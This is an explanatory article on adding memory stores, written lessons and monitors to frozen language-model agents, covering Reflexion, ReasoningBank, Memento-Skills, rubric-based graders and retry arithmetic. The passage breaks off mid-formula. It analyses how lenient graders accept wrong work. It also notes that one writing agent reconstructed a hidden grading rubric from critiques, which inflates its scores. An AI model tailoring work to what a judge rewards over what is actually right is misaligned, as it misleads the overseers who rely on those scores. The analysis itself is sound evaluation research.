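# Memory and monitoring systems added to frozen language models: how written lessons change behaviour, and their limits

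## What does it mean to add memory and monitoring to a frozen model?

A memory and monitoring system for a language model is software that records the model's work, keeps notes on what succeeded and what failed, and shows the model some of those notes when a related task comes up. Many systems also check the model's actions and block or redirect some of them. Engineers call the model frozen because it stays exactly as its developer trained it. The added software is called the wrapper. Most current designs descend from Reflexion, a 2023 system in which a model wrote a critique of each failed attempt and read it before trying again.

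### Weights, context and agents

A language model is a neural network made up of layers of simple calculating units, with numbers called weights that set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage, developers train the network further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiology images. Inference is the ordinary use of the model after training, when it takes in text and produces text without any change to its weights.

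The context is the text given to the model as input. It includes the user's request and anything the software adds, such as standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, file contents and search results. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Information outside the window can affect the next output only if training has already built it into the weights.

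A model can still pick up a new task from its context alone. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the usual example, in which a prompt lists a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, and the model translates it. Researchers call this in-context learning and first demonstrated it systematically with OpenAI's GPT-3. The term "learning" is used loosely, since nothing persists once the prompt is gone.

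How fixed numbers can behave as though someone had changed them is still partly a puzzle. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived part of an answer at Google Research. They studied the transformer block, the repeating unit of nearly all current language models, which first mixes information between tokens and then passes the result through a layer with a weight matrix $W$. For a context $C$ and an input token $x$, they proved that

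$$T_W(C, x) = T_{W + \Delta_x W(C)}(x)$$

where $T$ is the output of the block. On the left the block reads the context with its original weights. On the right it reads no context, and a small correction $\Delta_x W(C)$ to the weights makes up for the loss exactly. The hardware never computes this correction, which differs from token to token, and the stored $W$ is the same before and after. Text in the context can therefore do the work of a small, temporary weight change. The result is an algebraic identity, which the researchers checked on transformers trained on simple linear functions, and it does not predict which instructions a large commercial model will follow.

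An agent can take many actions in a row, while a chatbot waits for the user after each answer. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a program, such as a file editor or a web search, that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model then chooses its next action. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its observations, actions and result.

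Agents repeat their mistakes if nothing carries over between sessions. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant that works on the same codebase all week and on Monday retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

### Why deployed models stay frozen

The direct remedy would be to train the model on Friday's failure. Few organisations do this, which *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026) attributes to the cost and complexity of continual updates. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but later training can be far cheaper. The report cites a fine-tune of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 that reportedly cost about $10,000. Suitable data may be scarcer than money. *Memento-Skills* gives an invented example of a support team with about 200 mishandled tickets. The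 team's resident professor warns that training on so few would overfit, meaning that the model would come to fit those tickets and little else.

Many users cannot retrain the model because they reach it through an API, which lets their software exchange text with the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some developers have let customers order a fine-tuned copy, but that option is narrowing. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, restricted it in July to organisations that had used a fine-tuned model within the past 60 days, and will stop accepting new jobs from those organisations on January 6, 2027. Open-weight models do not have this barrier because anyone can download their weights.

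Retraining also carries risk. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, point to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages abilities the model already had, and to the new evaluation and safety testing that every update requires. These risks are not in dispute, but all three work for The Memory Company, whose memory service they were testing, so they have an interest in making retraining look unattractive.

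A deployed model is frozen only between updates, which developers often make by further fine-tuning. Between updates, nothing that happens on Friday reaches the model on Monday unless software carries it there.

### The loop, with a broken build

Carrying a lesson forward takes five steps: act, grade, write, retrieve, and act again. For example, a company might ask its coding agent to upgrade a date-handling library in its billing program.

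**Act.** The agent raises one version number in the file that lists the program's libraries and submits the change. It does not regenerate the lock file, which records the exact version of every library.

**Grade.** The company's build server tries to assemble the program and stops with an error because the two files do not match. The grader here is an ordinary program, but in other systems it is a person or a second model. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a grader that uses its own context window to compare the work with a written rubric, so that the agent's reasoning does not influence the grade.

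**Write.** The wrapper gives the model the trajectory and the verdict and prompts it to write a lesson. The model writes: "When you change a library version in the billing program, run the lock command before submitting. The build server rejects mismatched files." The wrapper saves this in the memory store, which can be a database or a plain text file. The system that Tablan and colleagues tested writes to the store only after the verdict, because a note made halfway through a task may contain a confidently stated mistake.

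**Retrieve.** A week later someone asks the agent to upgrade a different library, the one that sends web requests. The new session starts with nothing from the earlier one in its context. The wrapper searches the store for items that fit the new task, finds the rule about lock files and copies it into the context. In some designs the agent has to call the search itself.

**Act again.** The agent raises the version number, runs the lock command and submits, and the build succeeds. The new trajectory then goes to the grader.

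Unlike memory, which changes what the model reads before it acts, a monitor changes what happens to the action afterwards. For example, the company could install a script that rejects any submission in which the list of libraries has changed but the lock file has not. The script would have stopped the first mistake, before any lesson existed, and it would stop a later one even if the model read the rule and ignored it.

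Versions of the loop are already on the market. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reports that on May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced dreaming for its hosted agents, a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and the existing memory store, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the stored memories. Developers can let the revisions happen automatically or review each change first.

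### The formula

Du writes the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The first is for acting. $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $x_t$ is the present input, which may be a user's message or the output of a tool. $M_t$ is the entire memory store at that step, and $\mathcal{R}$ is retrieval, which takes the store and the input and returns a selection. $g_t$ stands for the agent's current goals and $\theta$ for the model's weights. $\pi$ is the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule by which a system chooses actions.

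The second equation describes writing to the store. The update procedure $\mathcal{U}$ adds, merges or deletes items. It takes the store, the input, the action, the environment's feedback $o_t$ (the error message from the build server) and the grade $r_t$, and outputs the store for the next step.

Because the model is frozen, $\theta$ has no time subscript, while $M_t$ does. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, use a very similar formula and stress that memory affects behaviour through the retrieval term, with no update to $\theta$. A stored lesson therefore has no effect on a step unless $\mathcal{R}$ returns it. The equations also form a loop, because actions affect what the system writes and what it writes affects later actions. Du warns that one bad entry can pollute the store for many steps. If the coding agent had concluded "never upgrade libraries in the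 billing program", the wrapper would have delivered that rule just as reliably.

Retrieval, $\mathcal{R}$, limits how much memory text the model reads. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) compares it with putting every lesson in the context. If each of $N$ experiences adds a lesson of at most $B$ tokens, the memory text in the context can grow to $NB$ tokens without retrieval. Because the model rereads that text on every task, the total reading can grow with the square of $N$. If retrieval returns at most $K$ lessons, the model reads at most $KB$ tokens of them per task, however large the store becomes. With 1,000 lessons of 100 tokens each, the model would read 100,000 tokens per task without retrieval and 500 with $K = 5$. The bound does not cover storage or search.

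### Base policy and wrapped policy

The formula makes it possible to separate two things that everyday talk about "the agent" runs together. The base policy is how the frozen model tends to act when it gets the task and no stored lessons. The wrapped policy is how the model and its wrapper act as one system. The Memento-Team express the memory part of the relation between them as

$$\pi^{\mu}(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

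Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action and $c$ is one item in the store. The term $\mu(c \mid s, M_t)$ is the probability that retrieval picks $c$, and $p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$ is the probability that the frozen model takes action $a$ with $c$ in its context. The sum over all items gives the probability that the whole system takes action $a$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coding agent's model handles the lock file correctly in 30% of upgrades without any lesson and in 95% with the rule in view. Suppose also that retrieval finds the rule 80% of the time and otherwise returns something irrelevant, which leaves the model at 30%. The equation then gives the wrapped policy a success probability of $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.82$, while the base policy stays at 0.30. The model's probabilities with and without the rule were both fixed when it was released, so the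 improvement comes from the rule and the way of finding it that were added during the week.

If the company deleted the store, the agent would go back to succeeding 30% of the time on the next upgrade. But some traces of the episode would survive outside the wrapper. The repository would still contain a correct lock file, and its history would show how the second upgrade went, so an agent that read the history might get the step right without any lesson. To measure what the memory contributes, an experimenter has to reset the lock file and the history too. One successful build would also prove little, since the base policy succeeds by luck nearly a third of the time. The experimenter needs to compare the results with a no-memory baseline, in which the same model attempts the same tasks many times with an empty store.

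### Neighbouring techniques

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, also searches a collection of texts and copies the best matches into the context. It usually lacks the second equation, because its library holds manuals or policies that people wrote beforehand, and the agent's failures add nothing to it. Tablan and colleagues tested this difference. Their baseline agent handled simulated bank customers with a search tool over roughly 700 policy documents. Other versions of the agent had the same tool and could also store lessons after each graded conversation. Over four attempts at each of 97 tasks, the baseline's success rate stayed flat, while the agents with a memory started at about the same rate and improved. Because the tasks were the same each time, the experiment shows that lessons carry over between attempts, but not how much they help with unfamiliar work.

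Chat history is a record of what happened, usually within a single conversation. A lesson is a conclusion drawn from such a record, based partly on the grade. When a history outgrows the window, software commonly replaces the older part with a summary, and Du describes how repeated summaries lose rare details. His example is a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which may well be gone by the third round of compression. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) presents a method that instead writes each dialogue turn into a model's parameters and later recalls the turns with a mean score of 63.1% across five models. This method changes $\theta$, despite the word "frozen" in the title.

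That change to $\theta$ also defines fine-tuning. It affects every later input without a retrieval step that could fail, and it takes up no room in the context. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), adaptation through the prompt carries no risk of catastrophic forgetting but has to fit within a finite context. Fine-tuning also stores what a model learned in that model's own parameters, whereas people can read a store of written lessons, correct it and, as Farhat and colleagues point out, move it to another agent. Tablan and colleagues swapped stores between Mistral Large, an open-weight model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each model did better with the other's store than with no memory, by 22 percentage points for Mistral and 7 for Claude.

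## How does the system turn outcomes into written lessons?

In the lock-file example, the wrapper got its lesson by showing the model a failed attempt and prompting it for a rule. The model that writes the lesson is often the same one that acts, but with a different prompt. Designs differ more in what they store, which may be full records of past attempts, comments on those attempts, general rules, or programs that the agent can run again. The form of an entry affects how much a new task can differ from the original before the entry stops helping.

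### From a verdict to an entry

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent on a shopping site that was asked for the date of the user's first purchase. Without memory, the agent looked at a table headed "Recent Orders" and answered with the most recent date in it. Turning that failure into a written lesson takes several steps, and each can lose information.

The wrapper first assembles material for the writer. A browsing session in Ouyang and colleagues' tests could run to 30 steps, each with a long page of text, so they replace the page text with the agent's own reasoning at each step. This makes the record much shorter, but the writer gets no information about anything on a page that the agent didn't mention, such as a link to the full order history.

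The grader adds its verdict, often a single word such as "failure", which does not identify the step that went wrong. The visible error may come well after its cause. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) calls this the credit assignment problem, a term from reinforcement learning, and describes a chain in which one bad action leads to two more. The writing model has to trace the chain back to its start by reading the record, and it may get this wrong. On the shopping site, the agent went wrong before it typed any date, when it mistook a table of recent orders for a complete list.

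The writer also has to decide how general to make each lesson. "Open the order history and go to its last page" helps only on sites with the same layout, while "Check that a list is complete" could help almost anywhere but gives the agent less to act on. Developers tend to favour general lessons. Ouyang and colleagues ask for lessons that do not depend on particular websites or queries. Gallego (2026), in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, tells the model to choose general file names, such as "research notes", instead of names tied to one numbered task.

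Last, the wrapper stores the entry. ReasoningBank adds new entries without ever changing the old ones. Gallego's agent can also edit an existing file. *Memento-Skills* rewrites the entry that it identifies as the cause of a failure, and tests the change before keeping it.

### One failure in four forms

The shopping agent's mistake was real, but the entries that follow are made up to show how different stores might record it.

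A raw trajectory would contain the user's question, each page the agent opened, each action, the wrong date and the verdict. Because it keeps everything, a better writer could later draw a different lesson from it. But the entry is long, and the next model to read it has to work out what went wrong. That model might even copy the failed actions as though they were a good example. *R2D2* (2025) reduces this risk by trimming what it stores. When an action fails, it keeps only the steps up to the first error, and when the agent takes a wrong route through a site, it keeps a corrected stretch of the route. It attaches written reflections to both.

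A verbal reflection is a comment on one attempt, such as "I answered from the Recent Orders table, which shows only the latest purchases. I should have opened the full order history and looked for the earliest date." This states the diagnosis briefly and explicitly but leaves out the evidence, so a later reader cannot check whether the table really was incomplete. Such a reflection is most useful if the agent retries the same question.

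A general rule also leaves out the episode: "When a question asks for the first, the last or the total, make sure the list on the screen is complete before answering." This rule could help an agent counting support tickets on a different site. But it leaves out the location of the order history, so the agent has to find that again.

An executable skill stores the procedure as code:

```
def first_purchase_date(site):
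    site.open("My Account", "My Orders")
    site.go_to_last_page()
    return site.last_row()["Date"]
```

The agent can run this code without thinking the problem through, and the code will do the same thing every time, even on a site that lists the oldest orders first, where it returns the wrong date. The code doesn't explain why it goes to the last page, so an agent reading it may not notice that the reason no longer holds. The failed attempt alone could not have supplied this code, because the agent never reached the last page, and somebody has to find a route that works before a skill can store it.

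Many systems mix these forms. ReasoningBank keeps the original trajectory in the same file as its lessons but shows the agent only the lessons. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a memory manager keeps dated events, domain-specific rules and skill files for the agent, and links a user's current details to the events that established them. The manager is a model trained for this job, while the agent's policy stays fixed.

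### Three systems from 2023

Reflexion showed that a model could improve on a repeated task by reading its own written criticism. It has three parts: an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes a short comment from the trajectory, the score and any earlier comments. The system usually stores one to three of these comments.

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only environment, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or cooling a tomato in the fridge. A simple program made the agent stop and reflect if it repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials, the agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that restarted without writing anything stopped improving after six or seven trials. Many of its failures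 began when it acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up.

They also compared two of the four forms. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, one agent was given its most recent trajectory before each retry, and another was also given a written reflection on it. The reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. The grader compared each answer with the correct one, so the agent was reliably told when it was wrong, which would not happen in most ordinary use. Every retry was also on the same question, so the result does not show that a reflection helps with a different question. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that still uses this design, keeping its last three reflections and discarding the oldest when a new one arrives.

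Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues published in 2023, stored skills as programs. GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing small programs, which it revised in response to error messages and the state of the game. When a second GPT-4 call confirmed that a program had done its task, the system added it to a library with a description for later searches. New programs could call old ones, so the agent built complicated procedures out of simple ones. Voyager first showed that a language model could accumulate a library of working code and use it in a new game world, with its weights unchanged.

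ExpeL, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, also appeared in 2023 and addressed a problem Reflexion had left open, how to carry a lesson to a different task. The agent first practised on a set of training tasks, with retries, so it often had both a failed and a successful attempt at the same task. The model then compared the two and kept a list of general insights, which it added to, edited and voted on as it made more comparisons. On new tasks the agent got a single attempt, with the list and some similar past successes in its context. It did better than the same agent without this experience, which was early evidence that insights can help on tasks other than the ones that produced them.

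### ReasoningBank: lessons from self-judged attempts

ReasoningBank, developed by Ouyang and colleagues, learns while it works through a stream of tasks, without access to the correct answers. ExpeL, by contrast, had a separate practice phase. After each task, the same model that did the work labels the attempt a success or a failure, based on the user's request, the agent's actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's response.

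The writer gets one of two prompts, depending on the label. It must explain either why a successful attempt worked and what strategy would carry over, or what caused a failure and how to prevent it. It can produce up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short text. Yan and Lee (2026), in a Google article also titled *ReasoningBank*, contrast these lessons with simple procedures, such as clicking the "Load More" button. A lesson from a failure might be to first check which page is open, because the agent once got stuck loading results endlessly.

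For a new task, the wrapper finds the most similar earlier request and copies the items from that one experience into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. It also prompts the agent to state at each step whether it will use each item.

The main test used WebArena, a benchmark of 684 tasks on working copies of shopping, forum, coding and administration sites. Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with an agent that had no memory and with two older memory systems. Synapse keeps trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts step-by-step routines from successes. All three memory systems used the same retrieval and storage code, so only the content of the entries differed. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

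| What the store holds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Routines (AWM) | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

Lessons gave the best results with every model, while routines made Claude slightly worse than having no memory. But Synapse and AWM store only successes, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the memory's form from the effect of using failures. A smaller experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shopping tasks does. The agent completed 39.0% of the tasks without memory. With memories of successes only, it completed 40.6% using trajectories, 44.4% using routines and 46.5% using lessons. The gap between routines and lessons is about four tasks, which could easily be chance. Adding failures raised the completion rate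 to 49.7% with lessons and lowered it to 42.2% with routines. A routine drawn from a failed attempt records steps that didn't work, whereas a lesson can explain what to avoid. The strongest argument for written lessons in these results is therefore that they let the agent use its failures.

Gains were smaller elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. On the part of the Mind2Web benchmark that tests unfamiliar kinds of website, Flash completed 1.6% of the 912 tasks without a wrong step, up from 1.0% (about 15 tasks, up from 9). The lessons improved individual steps there more than whole tasks.

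On the shopping tasks, the grader's label matched the true result only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated graders of different accuracy. Success rates were similar for any accuracy between 70% and 90%, and highest when every label was right. The simulation tested only the effect of the labels, and a correct label can still lead to a mistaken lesson. Grading and writing lessons used extra tokens, but the agent took fewer steps, so the total per task rose by only about 4%.

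In another version, the agent makes five attempts at the same task, and the writer sees all of them together. This makes credit assignment easier, because a step that appears in the successes but not in the failures is a good candidate for the cause of success. On the shopping tasks, an attempt picked at random from the five succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the ordinary version.

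### Guidelines distilled from feedback

Gallego's system is for open-ended writing, such as film reviews, which lacks the definite end state of a web task. A second model grades each response using a rubric, a scoring guide that the writing agent never sees, and returns a critique and a score. The agent then uses ordinary file tools to record what it should do next time, either in a new file or by editing an old one. In one of his examples, the critique is that a response was too wordy and paid too little attention to photography, and the agent turns this into a guideline for all writing about images. Before a later task, the agent lists the files in its memory folder and opens the ones whose names look relevant, so it is likely to miss a badly named file.

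Gallego built a benchmark of 42 writing scenarios in five categories, including film criticism, ethical advice and a deliberately chaotic style in which broken grammar earns credit. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro three related tasks in a row from each category. After two rounds of feedback, the agents with memory matched or beat a version that criticised and rewrote every draft using the rubric itself. They also cost much less per task with Claude, the only model whose costs he plots.

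In a longer run of 12 mixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 out of 1 with memory and feedback and 0.52 without either. It had written eight files by the end. The scores cover only the final tasks in each category, so they rest on few examples. The baseline agent had the same file tools but never received a critique, so the comparison tests feedback and memory together.

The sample files help explain the size of the gain. The file for the chaotic style lists requirements with weights of 30%, 25%, 20% and 15%, and the 15% for breaking grammar rules matches the hidden rubric. The agent had largely reconstructed the rubric from the critiques it received. A client with fixed preferences would want this, and no agent could guess without feedback that a reader prefers broken grammar. But the gain then measures how much it helps to know what the judge rewards, and the same judge model gave both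 the feedback and the final scores. A file can also be inconsistent. The one for ethical advice first asks for a balance between ethical frameworks, then bans the language of one of them.

### Memento-Skills: rewriting the procedure

Each entry in the Memento-Skills library is a folder containing a text file that specifies the skill, along with its prompts and helper scripts. The agent starts with five basic skills, such as web search and running terminal commands, and expands the library in a cycle of reading, acting and writing.

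For each task, a router picks a skill, or the system creates one if nothing fits. The model carries out the task with the skill in its context. A judge, another model call, then compares the result with the reference answer. The system updates the skill's success rate, which is a simple estimate of the skill's value. If the answer was correct, the system does nothing more.

After a failure, the writer receives the full record of the attempt and the judge's reasons. It adds a general tip to a separate list and identifies the skill most responsible for the error. Usually it edits that skill's files, for example by adding a check or an alternative method. If the skill has had enough trials and its success rate is below a threshold, the system writes a new skill or rebuilds the old one on a different plan. The system then runs the new version on a generated test case and restores the old version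 if the test fails. Finally, the agent retries the original task, up to a fixed number of times.

The Memento-Team ran this with Gemini 3.1 Flash on two sets of questions. One was GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that need browsing, tools and several steps of reasoning. During training on 100 GAIA questions, accuracy rose from 65.1% on the first attempt to 91.6% by the third round. Most of this rise might not carry over to new questions, because the agent was retrying the same ones with a judge that had the answers. On 65 new questions it scored 66.0%, against 52.3% for a version that could retrieve skills and collect feedback but could not rewrite or add skills, a difference of about nine questions. The team found that the agent never used most of its improved skills in the test, because the training and test questions had too little in common. A few widely useful skills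 may account for the gain.

Transfer was better on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions in eight subject areas. After training on 788 questions, the system scored 38.7% on 342 new ones, compared with 17.9% for the version without rewriting. Training expanded the library from 5 skills to 235, compared with 41 after GAIA. The system often reused a skill refined on one biology question when answering another. Both comparisons show the value of rewriting skills, but not how much the whole system adds to the model, because neither includes an agent with no memory.

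### Retrieval as the part that learns

Memento-Skills takes its theory from *Memento 2* (Wang, 2025). The theory starts from the formula for the wrapped policy, which combines the retrieval probabilities $\mu$ with the frozen model's $p_{\text{LLM}}$. Wang aims to show that such a system can learn in the strict sense of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. In such a process, the current state and the chosen action are enough to give the probabilities of what happens next. The situation $s$ does not meet this condition for an agent with a memory, since the same request can lead to different behaviour on Monday and on Friday. Wang therefore puts the store into the state and defines $x = (s, M)$. He also changes what counts as the choice. The learner no longer picks the action $a$ but only the item $c$ to retrieve, and the frozen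 model's response becomes part of the environment. In the Memento-Team's notation, the probability of moving from $x$ to a new state $x'$ is

$$\mathcal{P}^{\text{LLM}}(x' \mid x, c) = \sum_{a} p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)\; \mathbf{1}\{x' = (s', \text{Write}(M, s, a, r))\}\; \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a)$$

The first factor is the model's probability of taking action $a$ after reading $c$. The middle factor is 1 if the new store is what the writing procedure would produce from this action and its reward $r$, and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the probability that the outside world moves to situation $s'$ after this action. The sum runs over every action the model might take.

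Standard methods apply to the problem in this form, including policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and changing it to favour what scored well. Wang treats writing to memory as the estimating step, because it records how actions turned out, and reading from memory as the improving step, because it uses those records to choose better actions. He proves that a version of this procedure converges to the best retrieval policy if rewards have a fixed limit and the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rewards count, is below 1.

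The best retrieval policy can still be a poor one. The wrapped policy is a weighted average of how the model acts with each stored item, so for any action

$$\pi^{\mu}(a \mid s, M) \le \max_{c \in M} p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

In the lock-file example, the model succeeded 95% of the time when the rule was in its context, so even perfect retrieval from that store could not have achieved a higher rate. Improving on that rate would require a better entry or a better model.

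A second result concerns the entries. It limits how far the wrapped policy can fall short of the best possible one:

$$\sup_{s} \left|V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi_M}(s)\right| \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(\varepsilon_{\text{LLM}}(r_M) + \delta_M\big)$$

$V$ is the total reward that a policy can expect from a given situation, so the left side is the largest shortfall in any situation. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The coverage radius $r_M$ is the farthest a new situation can be from the nearest stored one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{LLM}}(r_M)$ is the error the model makes when it applies a stored entry to a situation that far away. $\delta_M$ is the error from retrieving the wrong item. As the store fills up, the radius shrinks, and so does the limit on the shortfall.

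The fraction in front can make the limit very loose. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it equals 200, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 20. The inequality is therefore uninformative unless the two errors add up to less than 0.1. Good coverage can also require many entries. If $n$ entries spread evenly through a space of $d$ dimensions, the radius shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many entries, or about a thousand times when $d$ is 10. This is one reason to expect better results on a narrow subject than on a broad one, as the difference between HLE and GAIA suggests.

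The Memento-Team also trained the router, which supplies $\mu$. They generated artificial requests for about 3,000 skills and used them to adjust a small embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. Only the large model that acts is frozen. In tests on real tasks, the router's first choice was suitable 53% of the time before training and 58% after, and the share of tasks solved went from 79% to 80%.

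Wang's account assumes that reading does not make the policy worse and that the recorded feedback is informative. The second assumption is reasonable on GAIA and HLE, where a judge has the answer key, but a company's support agent has no answer key. The theory also describes a store of past cases that only grows, whereas Memento-Skills overwrites its entries and can lose a good version if the generated test doesn't detect that an edit made it worse. The team's HLE training curve rose from 30.8% to 54.5% over four rounds, and the team interprets its flattening as a sign that the system was converging as the theory predicts. The curve would also flatten if the remaining questions were too hard for the model.

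## How does a monitor change what the agent does?

A monitor, such as the lock-file script, can stop a mistake that a written lesson failed to prevent. Some monitors send finished work back for another attempt, some use records of past results to choose what the agent tries, and some check each action before it runs. How much they help depends on how often the base policy produces something good and how often the monitor is wrong.

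### Returning work for another attempt

Anthropic's rubric-based grader is part of Outcomes, a feature that entered public beta for developers in May 2026. The developer writes a task description for the agent and a rubric for the grader. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader scores each criterion separately and explains what passed and what failed. If anything failed, the agent gets the explanation and tries again. The loop ends when the work passes, when someone interrupts it or when it reaches the iteration limit, which is 3 by default and 20 at most. It also ends if the rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because the rubric contradicts the task description.

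*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, shows a complete run. The agent had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars, covering seven topics. The rubric required the grader to open every cited web page and search it for the quoted words. The first draft failed on two topics because it gave no figure for demand charges and took a charging company's net loss from a news article. The second draft failed because it cited a press release that the company had filed with the US securities regulator, while the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed about 13 minutes after the run began.

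The grader in this run was the same model as the writer and had the same tools, but it did not have the writer's reasoning in its context, so it had to check the citations itself. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader with a vague rubric tends to approve everything. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges, the grader can pass the brief after finding a paragraph on the subject, whereas a rubric that requires a figure in dollars per kilowatt makes the grader look for that figure.

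Anthropic reports that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its announcement doesn't include the tasks or the number of runs.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose an agent gets a certain kind of task right 20% of the time and has four independent attempts. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes the default limit as a first draft and three revisions, which makes four attempts. All four are wrong with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, so an agent with a perfect grader ends up with a right answer 59% of the time.

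Now suppose that the grader accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. An attempt is right and accepted with probability 0.20, wrong and accepted with probability $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$, and rejected with probability 0.72. The grader rejects all four with probability $0.72^4 \approx 0.27$. In the remaining cases it accepts something, and right and wrong answers share those cases in the ratio 20 to 8:

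$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{0.20}{0.28}\,(1 - 0.72^4) \approx 0.52 \qquad P(\text{wrong but accepted}) = \frac{0.08}{0.28}\,(1 - 0.72^4) \approx 0.21$$

The same calculation gives the results for other base rates, again with four attempts.

| Right answers per attempt | Wrong answers the grader accepts | Ends right | Ends wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
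| 20% | 10% | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| 5% | 10% | 16% | 31% | 53% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 34% | 66% |

The grader in the second row accepts one wrong answer in ten, and 29% of the work it accepts is wrong. Extra attempts do not lower that share. With 20 attempts the grader accepts something almost every time, but the result is right in only 71% of cases, compared with 99% for a perfect grader. Weaker models make the problem worse. At a base rate of 5%, about two thirds of the accepted work is wrong, and at 0% all of it is.

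Rejecting good work does less damage than accepting bad work. With a grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the loop still produces a right answer 55% of the time. Nowicki and Bhat also advise erring towards strictness, because a grader that is too strict adds a round, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version in place.

Real attempts are not independent. A 20% average could mean that the agent always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, so retries would add nothing. Feedback can make retries help more than independent attempts would, because a revision that responds to a specific complaint may be much more likely to succeed than the first draft.

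Graders differ in whether they more often reject correct work or accept wrong work. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that automatically writes test programs so that agents can learn from tasks that come without a grader. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, these programs' errors were mainly rejections of correct solutions, while the benchmark's official tests more often accepted wrong ones. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes a checker for a photo-editing task that failed finished work on four criteria because of one outdated assumption about the photo program's tag database. A language model that judged the same work disagreed with the checker on all four, which revealed the bug.

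False acceptances can be harder to find. *VeriEvolve* (2026) shows that a system can repair its automatically built graders once it has an example of wrong work they accepted. But the experiments used the benchmark's own verifier to find those examples, and a company without a trusted second grader would have to find them by hand.

### Choosing by past results

A monitor can also keep statistics on how actions turned out and use them to choose the next one. An early example from 2023 is reinforcement learning with experience memory (RLEM), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Semi-Parametric Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built around a table. Each row holds a task, an observation such as a web page, an action, and a Q value, which estimates the total reward that follows from taking this action. After each step the software updates the value for task $g$, observation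 $o$ and action $a$:

$$Q(g,o,a) \leftarrow \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\Big)\,Q(g,o,a) + \tfrac{1}{N}\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(g,o',a')\Big)$$

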